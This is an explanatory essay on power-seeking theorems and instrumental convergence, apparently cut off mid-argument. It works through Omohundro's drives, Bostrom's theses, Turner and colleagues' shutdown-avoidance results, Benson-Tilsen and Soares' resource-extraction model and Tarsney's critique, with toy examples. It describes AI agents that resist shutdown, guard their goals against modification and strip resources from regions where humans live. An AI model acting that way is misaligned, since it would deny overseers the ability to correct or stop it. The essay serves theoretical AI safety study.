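# What power-seeking theorems imply about shared final goals

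## Final goals, instrumental goals and the two claims of convergence

Power-seeking theorems are mathematical results about agents that pursue a goal as well as their environment allows. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proves the central ones. It shows that in environments with certain symmetries, most of the goals an agent might have make it optimal to keep options open and, in many cases, to avoid shutdown. If agents with very different goals would all seek power, does that show that they share a final goal?

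Some people say that power-seeking theorems imply shared final goals, some say they don't, and others say the premise is unproven. Much of the disagreement comes from two easy mistakes: treating means as ends, and treating "the same goal" as if it meant "the same outcome".

### Means and ends

Money is the usual example of a means. As Solomon (2010) wrote on the website AskPhilosophers, money is valuable only because people can buy what they really want with it. Someone who works overtime for the deposit on a house has money as an instrumental goal, which is a goal pursued because it helps to achieve something else. The house may also be a means, to comfort or a shorter commute. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) contains the classic argument that if each thing in such a chain owes its goodness to the next, the chain must end in something that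 is good in its own right.

That argument concerns what is really good, but predicting behaviour requires a narrower concept. A final goal (also "terminal goal" or "end") is whatever an agent values for its own sake, whether or not it is worth valuing. An agent can have one without having an inner life. Armstrong's *General Purpose Intelligence* defends the view that clever machines could have almost any goal. It uses a deliberately informal test, by which an agent has a goal if it reaches similar outcomes from very different starting positions. For example, if a machine ends up making ice cream whatever the circumstances, making ice cream is one of its goals.

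The same thing can be a means for one agent and an end for another. A saver and a miser may make identical bank deposits for forty years, and an observer who saw only the deposits could not tell them apart. If money stopped buying anything, only the saver would lose interest in it. Similarly, Armstrong argues that an AI that accumulated power only as a tool would stop if it found a better way of achieving its goals. So the fact that two agents both gather power is, by itself, weak evidence about either agent's final goals.

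### From Omohundro's drives to Bostrom's two theses

The idea that very different machines would adopt the same means goes back largely to the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro. Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, a paper that he presented at a conference in March 2008, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would have certain "drives", by which he meant tendencies "which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". On his list, such systems would tend to

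- model their own operation and improve themselves;
- clarify their goals and represent them as a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome according to how desirable it is;
- approximate rational economic behaviour;
- protect the utility function from modification, and their measurement of utility from corruption;
- protect themselves from harm;
- acquire resources and use them efficiently.

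*AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), the transcript of a conference talk, makes the argument using the example of a chess-playing robot. Better algorithms would improve every future game, so the robot has a strong reason to improve itself. But a careless edit that altered its goals would, by its present standards, spoil its whole future, so it also has reason to spell those goals out and guard them. It can't play chess if someone switches it off, so it has reason to resist that too. And space, time, matter and free energy help with almost any project, including chess. Omohundro says early on that he doesn't care what the goal is, and the argument depends very little on chess, since a robot that collected books would have the same reasons.

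Self-protection does depend on having a goal, though. Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, reduces it to a conditional: if your goal is to play good chess, and you play none once you are turned off, then you should try to stay on. A robot that lost the goal of playing chess and gained no other would have no reason to protect itself. *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), from Omohundro's firm Self-Aware Systems, likewise classes the drives as instrumental subgoals that arise in a wide variety of systems.

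The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea its usual form in *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012). He credits Omohundro but dislikes the word "drive" because it suggests a psychological urge. He points out that most people have good instrumental reasons to file a tax return, but nobody would say they have a drive to do it. He argues for two complementary theses.

The orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal. By intelligence, Bostrom means skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning. His examples of possible final goals are counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, calculating the decimals of pi forever, and maximising the number of paperclips. Even if there are objective moral facts that would motivate anyone who fully understood them, he argues, an agent could be very good at planning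 and still lack whatever faculty that understanding requires. Armstrong concedes that the thesis is false if taken literally, since an agent whose goal is to be much less efficient will not stay intelligent for long. He also sets aside goals so complicated that consulting them would severely impair the agent.

The instrumental convergence thesis is the claim that some instrumental goals would raise an agent's chances of success "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom discusses five: preserving oneself, keeping one's final goals intact, improving one's cognition, developing better technology, and acquiring resources.

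"Wide range" is an important qualification. An agent with reliable expert advice may have little use for more intelligence, and an agent whose competitors have already taken everything within reach may gain nothing by trying to expand. But some goals that sound modest fall inside the range. An agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips could keep acquiring resources to recheck that it had made 32, if it gave up nothing to get them.

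The phrase also determines what the thesis can be evidence for. Bostrom lets final goals vary and looks for means that stay constant, so he assumes that agents' final goals differ, or at least could. Even if every agent turned out to have the same final goal, the thesis might still be true of all the goals they could have had. But it would be odd to cite a result about agents with different final goals as proof that their final goals are the same.

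### Instrumental convergence and final-goal convergence

Final-goal convergence is the claim that sufficiently capable agents would come to have the same final goal. Armstrong states a version of this claim to argue against it. In his version, all superintelligences that humans design would have one of a small set of goals, where "small" means smaller than the range of motives found among people today. He distinguishes this from the convergence of instrumental goals, which he accepts but sets aside because those goals are only tools.

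*Instrumental Convergence*, an If Anyone Builds It web page that accompanies a book on superintelligence, uses drivers to illustrate the gap between the two claims. Drivers have many destinations, and nearly all of them stop for fuel at some point, but that doesn't mean they were all going to the petrol station.

One item on Omohundro's list counts against final-goal convergence. If capable agents tend to protect their final goals from change, then agents that start with different goals will tend to keep them different. Armstrong builds on this by arguing that anyone trying to build a superintelligence with a particular goal would try to stop that goal from changing. Final-goal convergence therefore requires nearly all such attempts to fail, including those by builders who foresaw the problem. He adds that failure alone would not be enough, because accidents that gave machines unintended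 goals could just as well make those goals more varied as reduce them to a few.

Final goals could still converge, and the orthogonality thesis doesn't refute that outright. The thesis concerns which agents could exist, and Armstrong says he is not trying to show that goals and intelligence vary freely as an agent develops. Someone could accept that a superintelligent paperclip-maker is possible and still hold that the processes that actually produce superintelligence make agents converge on some other final goal. That position needs an argument about those processes, and the fact that agents share instrumental goals doesn't provide one.

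### Two ways to share a final goal

Suppose two tennis players are playing a match, and each wants to win purely for the sake of winning. In one sense they have the same final goal, since "that I win this match" describes what each of them wants, but the outcomes they want exclude each other. For two supporters of the same player, a single result would satisfy both.

The players' goal is agent-relative, meaning that its content refers to the agent who has it. Philosophers define the distinction between agent-relative and agent-neutral in several ways (the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* lists three, not all compatible), but this simple definition is enough here. Ordinary language lets us describe agent-relative goals as either shared or distinct. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological ethics* describes two people who must each care for their own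 family as having distinct aims, but one could just as naturally say that both have the aim of looking after their family.

Agent-relative goals don't have to clash. Two runners who each want to finish a marathon can both succeed. Whether two agents who each want power can both succeed depends on what power consists of. If it means control over the same land, energy or people, their goals are much more likely to clash.

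Agents that seek power as a means relate to one another differently from agents that seek it as an end. Suppose two machines have the single final goal that there be as many paperclips as possible. They want the same outcome, and neither has a final preference about which of them controls the steel, so either would hand everything over to the other if that produced more paperclips. Bostrom similarly observes that software agents able to copy themselves may care little whether a particular body or program survives, so long as something with the same goal carries on. Now suppose each machine's only final goal is instead "that I have power". The same sentence describes both goals, but "I" refers to a different machine in each, so they have no common outcome to work for, and if power is scarce they are rivals. A proof that all advanced agents would share a final goal in this agent-relative sense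 would therefore give no reason to expect them to agree about how the world should go.

### The vocabulary of the theorems

The theorems use the framework of reinforcement learning, the branch of AI that trains systems with numerical rewards. Turner and colleagues illustrate it with the video game Pac-Man, in which the player steers a figure through a maze while ghosts chase it.

A state is a complete description of the situation at one moment, including where the figure is, where the ghosts are, and what is left in the maze. In each state the agent chooses among actions, which here are the directions it can move. A Markov decision process, or MDP, consists of the states, the actions, and the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to the next. These probabilities depend only on the present state and the action, so the past matters only through its effect on the present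 state.

A reward function represents a goal by assigning a number to each state. The game's ordinary score gives one reward function, but there are infinitely many others, such as one that gives 1 to a single arrangement of the maze and 0 to everything else. A policy is a rule that picks an action in every state. A policy is optimal for a reward function if no other policy collects more reward. Every reward function has at least one optimal policy, and some have many. For example, if all states earn the same number, every policy is optimal. Turner and colleagues use optimal policies to model highly intelligent agents, while acknowledging that the policies real systems learn are rarely optimal.

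"Collecting the most reward" is ambiguous until one fixes how much later rewards count. The discount rate, written γ (gamma), does this. It is a number between 0 and 1, and an agent that passes through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on receives a total of

R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + …

Suppose an agent can have a reward of 1 now or a reward of 3 two steps later. With γ = 0.5, the later reward is worth 3 × 0.25 = 0.75, so taking the 1 is better. With γ = 0.9, it is worth 3 × 0.81 = 2.43, so waiting is better. A high "discount rate" in this literature therefore means a patient agent, whereas in economics it means an impatient one.

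At γ = 1 future rewards are not discounted, and their sum over an endless future generally has no finite value. The theorems for that case instead use average reward, which is the reward per step in the long run. A reward of 100 followed by zeros forever averages 0, while a thousand steps with no reward followed by 1 at every step averages 1. An agent that maximises average reward is therefore indifferent to anything temporary and cares only about the states it ends up in.

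A terminal state is one the agent cannot leave, because every action leads back to it. Researchers often represent an agent's shutdown this way. The agent keeps receiving the terminal state's reward at every step, so if that reward is the highest available, the policy that maximises average reward leads to shutdown. Any tendency to avoid shutdown has to come from how rewards compare across states, not from the definition of a terminal state.

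In this set-up, a reward function can represent any ranking of states, including one that ranks states in which the agent is powerful highest. The model therefore covers agents that want power as a final goal as well as agents that want it only as a means. An MDP also contains only one agent. The ghosts are part of the environment and have no reward functions of their own, so the model cannot represent the difference between two agents that want the same outcome and two that each want power for themselves. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that they do not yet formally understand when seeking power would disempower others.

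On the reading closest to Bostrom's, the theorems show that agents with different final goals share instrumental goals. The philosopher Nick Land starts from Omohundro's drives but reaches the opposite view of final goals, that capable agents want power for its own sake. Sceptics of both positions hold that the theorems do not even show that the agents people are likely to build would share instrumental goals.

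## What the power-seeking theorems prove

All of these readings start from the same mathematics, which Turner and colleagues introduce with an eight-state environment small enough to check by hand. From a start state, the agent can enter a left room, enter a right room or shut down. Each room has a doorway, an upper state and a lower state, and the agent can step from the doorway to either of the other two. In the left room, the agent can stay in the lower state indefinitely, but from the upper state it must return to the lower state at the next step. The right room is the same, except that the agent can also stay in the upper state. Neither room leads back to the start, and shutdown is a terminal state.

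### Options as visit distributions

To compare the rooms without fixing a goal, Turner and colleagues describe each policy by where the agent would spend its time. A policy's visit distribution counts the agent's visits to each state, with a visit t steps ahead counting as γᵗ of a visit. Suppose γ is 0.5 and the agent is in the lower state of the left room. If it stays there forever, that state gets 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2 visits. If it moves up and down forever, the lower state gets 4/3 of a visit and the upper state gets 2/3. An agent that has shut down has only one possible visit distribution, with 2 visits to the shutdown state.

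A policy's total reward is the sum of each state's reward multiplied by its visits. If the upper-left state has reward 3 and the lower-left state has reward 1, moving up and down yields 4/3 × 1 + 2/3 × 3 = 10/3, while staying in the lower-left state yields 2. The environment alone determines which visit distributions are possible, and the reward function determines which of them is best. From the start state, four of the possible distributions come from going left, six from going right and one from shutting down.

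Some items can never be the only best choice. In the right room, for example, alternating between the upper and lower states is never better than staying in whichever gives more reward, so the proofs often don't need to include it. In the left room, alternating can be the only best choice because the agent can't stay in the upper state.

### POWER

Philosophers have defined power in many ways. Turner and colleagues choose the view that it is the ability to achieve a range of goals, and they measure it by averaging over reward functions:

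POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here V*(s, γ) is the largest total discounted reward the agent can collect from state s onward under a reward function R, and E is the average over some distribution of reward functions. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for starting in s, which the agent can't affect. Later steps have weights γ, γ², γ³, …, which add up to γ/(1 − γ), so multiplying by (1 − γ)/γ turns the total into a weighted average reward per step. Without this factor, the total would usually grow without limit as γ approached 1.

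Suppose each state's reward is an independent random draw, uniform between 0 and 1. After shutdown the agent receives the same reward at every step and cannot change it, so the POWER of shutdown is the average of one draw, 1/2. From the lower state of the right room, the agent can stay or move to the upper state and stay there, so it gets the higher of two draws. The chance that both draws fall below x is x², so the higher one averages 2/3, which is the state's POWER at any discount rate.

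The lower state of the left room comes in between, at (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ). The agent can still go to the upper state if the reward there is higher, but it can collect that reward only every other step. The value is about 0.61 at γ = 0.5 and falls to 7/12, or about 0.58, as γ approaches 1.

Each agent in this model maximises its own reward function, not POWER, which is an average over many reward functions that the agent doesn't have. A state can have high POWER and still be useless to a particular agent, such as one that gets reward only after shutdown.

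POWER also depends on the distribution. If the distribution contained only the reward function that gives a reward of 1 at shutdown and 0 everywhere else, shutdown would have a POWER of 1 and every state in the two rooms would have 0. So to show that the right room tends to offer more power, Turner and colleagues needed a comparison that doesn't depend on one choice of distribution.

### Orbits and the meaning of "most"

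The power-seeking theorems group reward functions into orbits. A reward function's orbit is the set of all reward functions you can get by rearranging its values among the states. With eight states, the orbit has 8! = 40,320 members if all the rewards differ. If one state has a reward of 1 and the rest have 0, the orbit has only eight members, one for each state where the 1 could go.

Let us say that a reward function favours going right if, at the start, going right is optimal and going left is not. It favours going left if the reverse is true. When Turner and colleagues say that going right is optimal for "most" reward functions, they mean that in every orbit, at least as many reward functions favour going right as favour going left. This is weaker than the ordinary meaning of "most", because ties count for neither side.

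A hand count with γ = 0.9 shows how much weaker it is. In the orbit with a single 1, three members favour left (the 1 is somewhere in the left room), three favour right, and two favour neither because the 1 is at the start or at shutdown. The definition allows this tie between left and right. If two states have reward 1 and six have reward 0, the orbit has 28 members, of which ten favour right, eight favour left and ten favour neither. More members favour right than left, but fewer than half favour right. The definition does guarantee that for at least half of each orbit, going left is not optimal unless going right is too. In this orbit, that holds for 20 of the 28 members.

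The count also gives every member of an orbit equal weight, however unlikely anyone would be to build an agent with that goal.

### The swap proof

To show that going right can never have the lower count, we can pair each state in the left room with its counterpart in the right room (doorway with doorway, upper with upper, lower with lower). We then swap the rewards within each pair and leave the rewards at the start and at shutdown unchanged.

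Suppose the original reward function favoured going left. Then some plan P through the left room earned more than any plan through the right room, and at least as much as shutting down. Every plan through the left room has a twin in the right room, which visits the matching states at the same times. After the swap,

- P's twin earns exactly what P used to earn;
- each plan through the left room earns what its own twin used to earn, which was less than P earned;
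- shutting down earns what it always did.

P's twin now earns more than any plan through the left room and at least as much as shutting down. Going right is therefore optimal and going left isn't, so the swap has turned a reward function that favours left into one that favours right.

Repeating the swap restores the original rewards, so the swap can't turn two different reward functions into the same one. Within an orbit, each reward function that favours left therefore has its own partner that favours right, so at least as many favour right as left.

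The argument doesn't work in reverse, because the left room has no counterpart to staying in the upper state of the right room. In the orbit with 28 members, ten favour right, and eight of those are partners of the eight that favour left. One of the other two has its 1s on both upper states, and the swap leaves it unchanged. The other has them on the upper-left and lower-right states, and the swap produces a tie because each room then has a 1 in a state where the agent can stay.

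Applying the same kind of swap to whole distributions of reward functions shows that, for most distributions, the right room's lower state has at least as much POWER as the left room's.

### The 2021 theorems

Proposition 6.9 generalises the two-room case. It compares two actions, and its main condition is that the visit distributions available after the larger action contain a copy of those available after the smaller one. A copy is an exact match after swapping some pairs of states. If the condition holds, the larger action is optimal at least as often as the smaller one for most reward functions, and it leads to at least as much POWER for most distributions. Both conclusions hold at every discount rate.

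Each conclusion also has its own condition. The conclusion about POWER requires that the agent be unable to return to its present state after taking the smaller action. Otherwise it could come back and take the larger action later, so it would not have given anything up. The conclusion about optimality requires that these two actions, or others with the same effects, be the only ways into the parts of the environment they lead to. If there were a third way in, swapping rewards would change the value of that route too. The two-room environment meets both conditions. The comparison can't be a tie in every orbit if the extra options include one that is uniquely best for some reward function, as they do in that environment.

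Turner and colleagues apply the proposition to a robot crossing a room that contains a vase. Breaking the vase immediately would reduce the robot's options, so optimal policies tend to avoid doing so. But they admit that exact copies are hard to find. Their next results need a looser kind of symmetry but cover only average reward (γ = 1).

In the two-room environment, an agent that maximises average reward can settle into six long-run patterns: staying in the lower-left state, alternating within the left room, staying in the upper state of the right room, staying in the lower state of the right room, alternating between those two, and being shut down. No pattern includes the doorways because the agent passes through each at most once.

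Theorem 6.13 compares two sets of long-run patterns. The theorem requires that the larger set contain a copy of the smaller one, and that any other pattern that could be uniquely best share no states with either set. Under these conditions, for most reward functions, the agent's best long-run pattern lies in the larger set at least as often as in the smaller one. For example, if a robot can move freely among three identical rooms and stand still anywhere, any two of the rooms together contain a copy of the third. So for most reward functions, the robot does at least as well by finishing in one of those two rooms as by finishing in the third.

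The theorem covers only where agents end up, not how they get there. A separate result, Proposition 6.12, shows that when γ = 1, states from which the agent can reach more long-run patterns tend to have more POWER. The two results usually agree, but in some environments seeking POWER would be a detour for most reward functions.

Corollary 6.14 is the result about shutdown. Suppose the agent can reach at least two states where it can stay forever, and let x be one of them. Then for most reward functions, some long-run pattern other than staying in x is optimal at least as often as staying in x. If there is a third such state, the two can't be optimal equally often in every orbit.

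For an ordinary state, this means only that the agent tends not to stay there. A robot may well cross the middle of a room, even if few reward functions would make it stop there for good. But shutdown is a terminal state, so an agent that ends up anywhere else must never enter it.

In the two-room environment, the agent can stay forever in any of four states: lower left, upper right, lower right and shutdown. If all eight rewards differ, shutdown has the highest reward of these four in exactly a quarter of the orbit. In the rest, the agent could get a higher average reward by staying in one of the other three, so shutting down maximises average reward in at most a quarter of the orbit.

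Turner and colleagues apply the corollary to a moment in Pac-Man when going left would run the player into a ghost. The player would then die and end in a terminal "game over" state that shows the final position. By going another way, the player could reach thousands of other long-run patterns. Going left therefore doesn't maximise average reward for most reward functions, even though most of these functions look nothing like the game's score.

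The word "survival" can mislead here, because the agent that dodges the ghost may be heading for a different "game over" screen where its reward is highest. It dodges the ghost because most of the final outcomes it might prefer can be reached only by staying alive for now.

### From optimal agents to retargetable ones

The corollary alone guarantees much less than the hand count showed. It implies only that, in at least half of each orbit, some alternative is at least as good as shutting down. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) closes much of this gap and also drops the assumption that agents choose optimally.

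A simplified version of Pac-Man has three endings: the ghost kills the player immediately, the player reaches a cherry, or the player reaches an apple. There are six ways to assign utilities of 10, 5 and 0 to these endings. Immediate death is best in two of them, and a fruit is best in the other four. Each assignment that favours death can be turned into two that favour fruit, one by swapping the utilities of death and the cherry, and the other by swapping the utilities of death and the apple.

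More generally, suppose n different permutations each turn every assignment that favours the smaller set of outcomes into one that favours the larger set, and the resulting assignments are all different. Then in each orbit, at least n times as many assignments favour the larger set as favour the smaller one. Counting ties, the larger set does at least as well as the smaller one in at least n/(n + 1) of the orbit. One permutation gives the 2021 result of one-half, two give two-thirds, and three give three-quarters.

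An example with three alternatives comes from *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which the player collects keys, swords, torches and amulets. Suppose the agent's reward is the total value of the items it holds at the end, with a fixed positive value for each kind of item. The first room contains only a key. If the agent leaves, it could finish with just a sword, just a torch or just an amulet. If some set of values makes the agent stay, swapping the key's value with the sword's, the torch's or the amulet's makes it leave. Leaving therefore does at least as well as staying in three-quarters of each orbit. With values of 4, 3, 2 and 1, for instance, the key is the most valuable item in only six of the 24 arrangements. Turner and Tadepalli also prove a general version for Markov decision processes, a conjecture in the 2021 paper. If the options from going right contain 500 copies of the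 options from going left, at least 500 times as many reward functions favour going right.

"Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power" goes beyond optimal agents to consider any procedure that takes a parameter, such as a utility function, and gives the probability of each outcome. The procedure is retargetable from a set of outcomes A to a set B if some permutation turns every parameter that makes A more likely than B into one that makes B more likely than A. Choosing the best outcome is retargetable, and so are many worse ways of choosing. Examples include Boltzmann-rational choice, which picks better outcomes with higher probability but not always, and satisficing, which picks at random among all outcomes above a threshold. A Pac-Man procedure that always runs into the ghost is not retargetable, because changing its parameter never changes what it does.

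Even an agent that minimises utility tends to stay alive. In the Pac-Man example, it picks a fruit in four of the six cases, as a maximiser does. An agent that ignores its utility function and picks one of the three endings at random avoids immediate death two-thirds of the time. A satisficer with a threshold of 3 shows a weaker tendency. It favours fruit in two of the six cases and is equally likely to pick death or fruit in the other four. The tendency to stay alive comes from the number of outcomes that survival makes possible, so it is hard to read as a sign that the agents value survival.

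The agent's tendency can also reverse depending on whether the parameter assigns values to actions or to outcomes. In *Montezuma's Revenge* the agent starts with five possible actions. If the reward depends only on which action it takes first, then in at least four-fifths of each orbit some action other than climbing down does at least as well as climbing down. If the reward depends instead on where the agent ends up, and climbing down is the only way to avoid dying, then most reward functions favour climbing down because it keeps more final states within reach.

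The parameter can also be the reward function that programmers use to train a system, with the whole training process as the procedure. Here retargetability depends on how good the training is. DQN, a deep reinforcement-learning algorithm from 2015, explores too poorly to leave the first room, whatever the reward. Go-Explore, a later algorithm, explores well enough that changing the reward probably would get it out. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that more impressive algorithms will tend to be more retargetable, and so more inclined to seek power.

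### Resources divided among regions

*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) presents an earlier model that represents resources directly, without counting goals. In this model, the universe consists of separate regions. At each step the agent divides its resources among them and acts in each one, and the resources it puts into a region determine what it can do there. Actions can use up resources or produce new ones. The agent's utility is the sum of the values it assigns to the regions' final states, and it picks the strategy with the highest total.

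Suppose the agent is indifferent to one region, possibly one where humans live, meaning that it assigns the same utility to every state the region could be in. Whether the agent would leave the region alone depends on whether it has what Benson-Tilsen and Soares call a "cheap lunch" there. This is a plan for the region that may need resources to start but eventually returns them and yields something new. Their example is solar panels, which take energy to build but later return it.

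Theorem 1 shows that if a cheap lunch fits alongside an optimal strategy, at least one optimal strategy extracts resources from the region. This conclusion is weak because other optimal strategies may leave the region alone. Theorem 2 shows that every optimal strategy extracts resources from the region if the extra resources would also let the agent do better elsewhere than it possibly could without them. A strategy that leaves the region alone can gain at most some amount u from the other regions. Using the cheap lunch gains more than u from them and loses nothing in the region itself, because the agent doesn't care what happens there. So a strategy that leaves the region alone can't be optimal.

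Theorem 3 extends this to an agent that cares somewhat about the region. If its best and worst outcomes for the region differ by Δu in utility, and the gain elsewhere from extracting resources is more than Δu, every optimal strategy still extracts resources. An agent that cared more about the region could have reason not to extract them.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate the model with a universe made of bits. Burning a 0 or a 1 yields one unit of energy and permanently ruins that bit, while turning a 0 into a 1 uses one unit. The agent wants as many 1s as possible, but gives more weight to some regions than to others. If it gives one region no weight, and there are at least as many 0s elsewhere as bits in that region, every optimal strategy burns all of the region's bits or all but one. Any two bits left over could have supplied the energy for another 1 elsewhere. If the agent does give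 the region some weight, it turns some of the bits into 1s and burns nearly all the others.

In this model, the agent's utility depends on the states of regions and not on how many resources it holds, so by construction it values resources only as a means.

### Four kinds of power in decision trees

The philosopher Christian Tarsney objects that these theorems assume too much about goals and environments to support a claim as general as Bostrom's. The reinforcement-learning results assume an agent that adds up rewards over time, and the resource model assumes specific rules about regions. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) uses decision trees instead. The agent moves along branches, some chosen by the agent and others determined by chance, until it reaches one of at least three possible outcomes. It has a utility for each outcome and maximises expected utility.

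Each part of a tree gives the agent a set of lotteries to choose from, where a lottery assigns a probability to each outcome. Tarsney treats power as the ability to choose from a wider range of lotteries. The agent picks the part of the tree that contains the lottery it likes best, and these choices show its instrumental goals.

To represent ignorance about the agent's final goals, he draws its utility function at random. He assumes that swapping utilities among outcomes never changes how likely a utility function is, that every range of utility functions with nonzero volume has nonzero probability, and that the agent is almost certain not to be indifferent among all outcomes. Convergence on the more powerful of two positions is weak if the agent is at least as likely to choose that position as the other, strict if the agent is more likely to choose it, and absolute if the agent chooses it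 with probability 1. Each condition must hold for every distribution that meets the three assumptions.

Tarsney then defines four ways in which one position can be more powerful than another.

- Inclusion: the more powerful position offers every lottery that the other one does, and at least one more. Convergence is strict but not absolute (Proposition 1). The agent can't do worse there, and some agents will do better, but for others the extra lotteries are worthless.
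- Interiority: the other position's lotteries all lie strictly inside the more powerful position's set, so the agent can adjust any of them slightly in every direction. Convergence is absolute (Proposition 2). Whatever lottery the agent likes best in the weaker position, the stronger one lets it move a little probability from a worse outcome to a better one.
- Permuted inclusion: the more powerful position's set includes the other one's after a relabelling of outcomes. Convergence is only weak (Proposition 3).
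- Permuted interiority: after a relabelling, the other position's lotteries lie strictly inside the more powerful position's set. Convergence is strict but not absolute (Proposition 4), because the agent may happen to prefer the particular outcomes that the weaker position offers.

Permuted inclusion is the closest of the four to the symmetry in Turner and colleagues' theorems. Tarsney's counterexample shows why an option that offers more lotteries isn't always more attractive. In a decision tree, going up gives outcomes A, B and C with probabilities (1/2, 1/3, 1/6). Going down gives a choice between two lotteries over the same outcomes, (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) and (1/6, 2/3, 1/6). Swapping A and B turns the upper lottery into the first of the lower ones, so going down counts as more powerful under permuted inclusion. But both lower lotteries move probability from A to B, so an agent goes up if it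 prefers A to B and down if it prefers B to A, and the two preferences are equally likely.

With some idealisation, the first two relations cover several of the instrumental goals on Omohundro's and Bostrom's lists. A destroyed agent has one lottery left, the one that results from doing nothing. If it could have got the same lottery by surviving and doing nothing, survival is at least as powerful as destruction, and usually more powerful. Free information can't shrink an agent's set of lotteries, since the agent could always ignore what it learned. Where interiority holds, the agent will accept a small enough risk of an outcome it dislikes for a chance at the more powerful position.

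But Tarsney concedes that inclusion and interiority are very demanding relations. Most real choices close off some possibilities and open others, so these relations will rarely rank one position above another.

### What varies and what stays fixed

| Result | What varies | What stays fixed | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turner and colleagues, Proposition 6.9 | The reward function and the discount rate | An environment in which one action's options contain a copy of another's | The action with more options tends to be optimal and to lead to more POWER |
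| Turner and colleagues, Theorem 6.13 | The reward function | The environment, and an agent that maximises average reward | The agent tends to end up in the larger of two sets of long-run patterns |
| Turner and colleagues, Corollary 6.14 | The reward function | The same, with other places where the agent can stay forever | The agent tends to avoid shutdown |
| Turner and Tadepalli | The parameter of a decision procedure | The outcomes, and a procedure that n permutations can retarget | At least n times as many parameters favour the larger set of outcomes |
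| Benson-Tilsen and Soares, Theorems 2 and 3 | What the agent values in other regions | The rules for resources, and little or no concern for one region | Every optimal strategy extracts resources from that region if they are useful enough elsewhere |
| Tarsney, Propositions 1 and 2 | The utility function | Two positions, one of which offers all the other's lotteries and more | The agent is more likely to choose the more powerful position, and almost certain to under interiority |
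| Tarsney, Propositions 3 and 4 | The utility function | Two positions that one can compare after relabelling outcomes | The agent is at least as likely to choose the more powerful position, and more likely to under permuted interiority |

The last column lists actions, destinations and resources, and no row contains a claim about which final goals agents have. In each proof, the agent's reward function, utility function or other parameter is an input, and nothing the agent does changes it. Tarsney explicitly assumes that his agents are certain their utilities will never change.

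## The view that the theorems show shared means among agents with different ends

Every proof takes the agent's goal as an input, so the results are most naturally read as describing a statistical regularity across many different goals. Turner and colleagues describe their work as a theory of the "statistical tendencies of optimal policies", and they compare the members of an orbit to voters deciding which of two states offers more power. People with different aims can vote the same way. A majority in favour of a bypass, for example, could include lorry drivers who want a faster route and shopkeepers who want less traffic outside.

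The swap proof fits this reading because it works by pairing goals that differ. It doesn't rely on the goals in an orbit sharing a highest-reward state. In an orbit without ties, each state has the highest reward under the same number of goals, so no state is best under all of them. Keeping options open is still the better choice under most of these goals.

Bostrom uses instrumental convergence in the same spirit. He lists three ways to predict what a superintelligence would do. The first two rely on working out its final goal. We could assume that its designers succeeded in giving it the goal they chose, or, if engineers copied it from a human brain, it might have inherited human motives. The third is instrumental convergence, which he thinks would allow some predictions even if we knew virtually nothing about the agent's final goals. Tarsney likewise starts with an observer who is "totally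 ignorant" of them. If the prediction works for an observer who doesn't know the final goal, seeing it come true can't tell that observer much about the goal.

### Nine islands and a harbour

Suppose a robot boat is in a harbour. It can shut down there for good, or it can sail into a bay and go on to any of nine islands. It can't wait in the harbour or the bay, and it can't leave an island once it has landed. It therefore has ten possible end states, shutdown and the nine islands. The boat maximises average reward, and no two end states have the same reward, so its behaviour depends only on which end state has the highest reward.

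In any orbit without ties, shutdown has a higher reward than all nine islands in exactly a tenth of the reward functions. In the other nine-tenths, an island has the highest reward, so leaving the harbour is optimal. Turner and Tadepalli's method gives the same figure, because shutdown's reward can be swapped with that of any of the nine islands.

If someone picks the boat's goal at random from the orbit, with every member equally likely, the boat leaves the harbour with probability 0.9. The goals of real agents may not be spread out this way.

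Suppose there are two boats, and someone picks a goal for each of them independently. Each boat has its own harbour and islands, so neither can get in the other's way. Both leave with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and both shut down with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, so they make the same first move with probability 0.82. But whichever end state is best for one boat, the probability that it is also best for the other is only 0.10.

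Having the same best island is a lenient test of whether two boats share a final goal, because they could still rank everything else differently. The chance that they rank all ten end states in the same order is one in 3,628,800.

With 99 islands instead of nine, there are 100 end states. The boats now make the same first move with probability 0.98 and want the same end state with probability 0.01. Adding islands increases agreement on the means and reduces agreement on the end, because each new island gives some boat another reason to leave the harbour and is another place for boats to disagree about.

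Most of the boats don't value options for their own sake. If the boat in the nine-island example has an anchor, it can stay in the bay forever. The bay is then an eleventh end state, and the only one that leaves the boat any choice about where to go next. Most boats would drop anchor there if they valued options for their own sake, but staying is best for only one goal in eleven. Shutdown is best for another one in eleven. For the other nine, the boat seeks power by entering the bay, then gives it up by sailing on to an island, where it has no options left.

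The orbit contains goals that make the bay best and goals that make shutdown best. Tarsney makes a similar point about agents with preferences about their own actions. He suggests that if we are ignorant of an agent's basic preferences, we should think it no more likely to be attracted to power-seeking for its own sake than to be averse to it.

### Reasoning backwards from behaviour

When many agents behave alike, we can't conclude from that alone that their goals are probably alike. *Instrumental convergence* (2025), a wiki entry on the online forum LessWrong, gives the example of travellers who land on a distant planet and find a huge structure of metal pipes and superconducting cables. They can reasonably infer that someone built it for a purpose, because moving materials and energy efficiently helps with many purposes. But for the same reason, they can't tell whether the builders wanted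 to make cars or computers.

The boats make it possible to put numbers on this. Compare two hypotheses about where their goals came from:

- Shared goal: someone picked one goal at random from the orbit and gave it to every boat.
- Separate goals: someone picked a goal at random for each boat.

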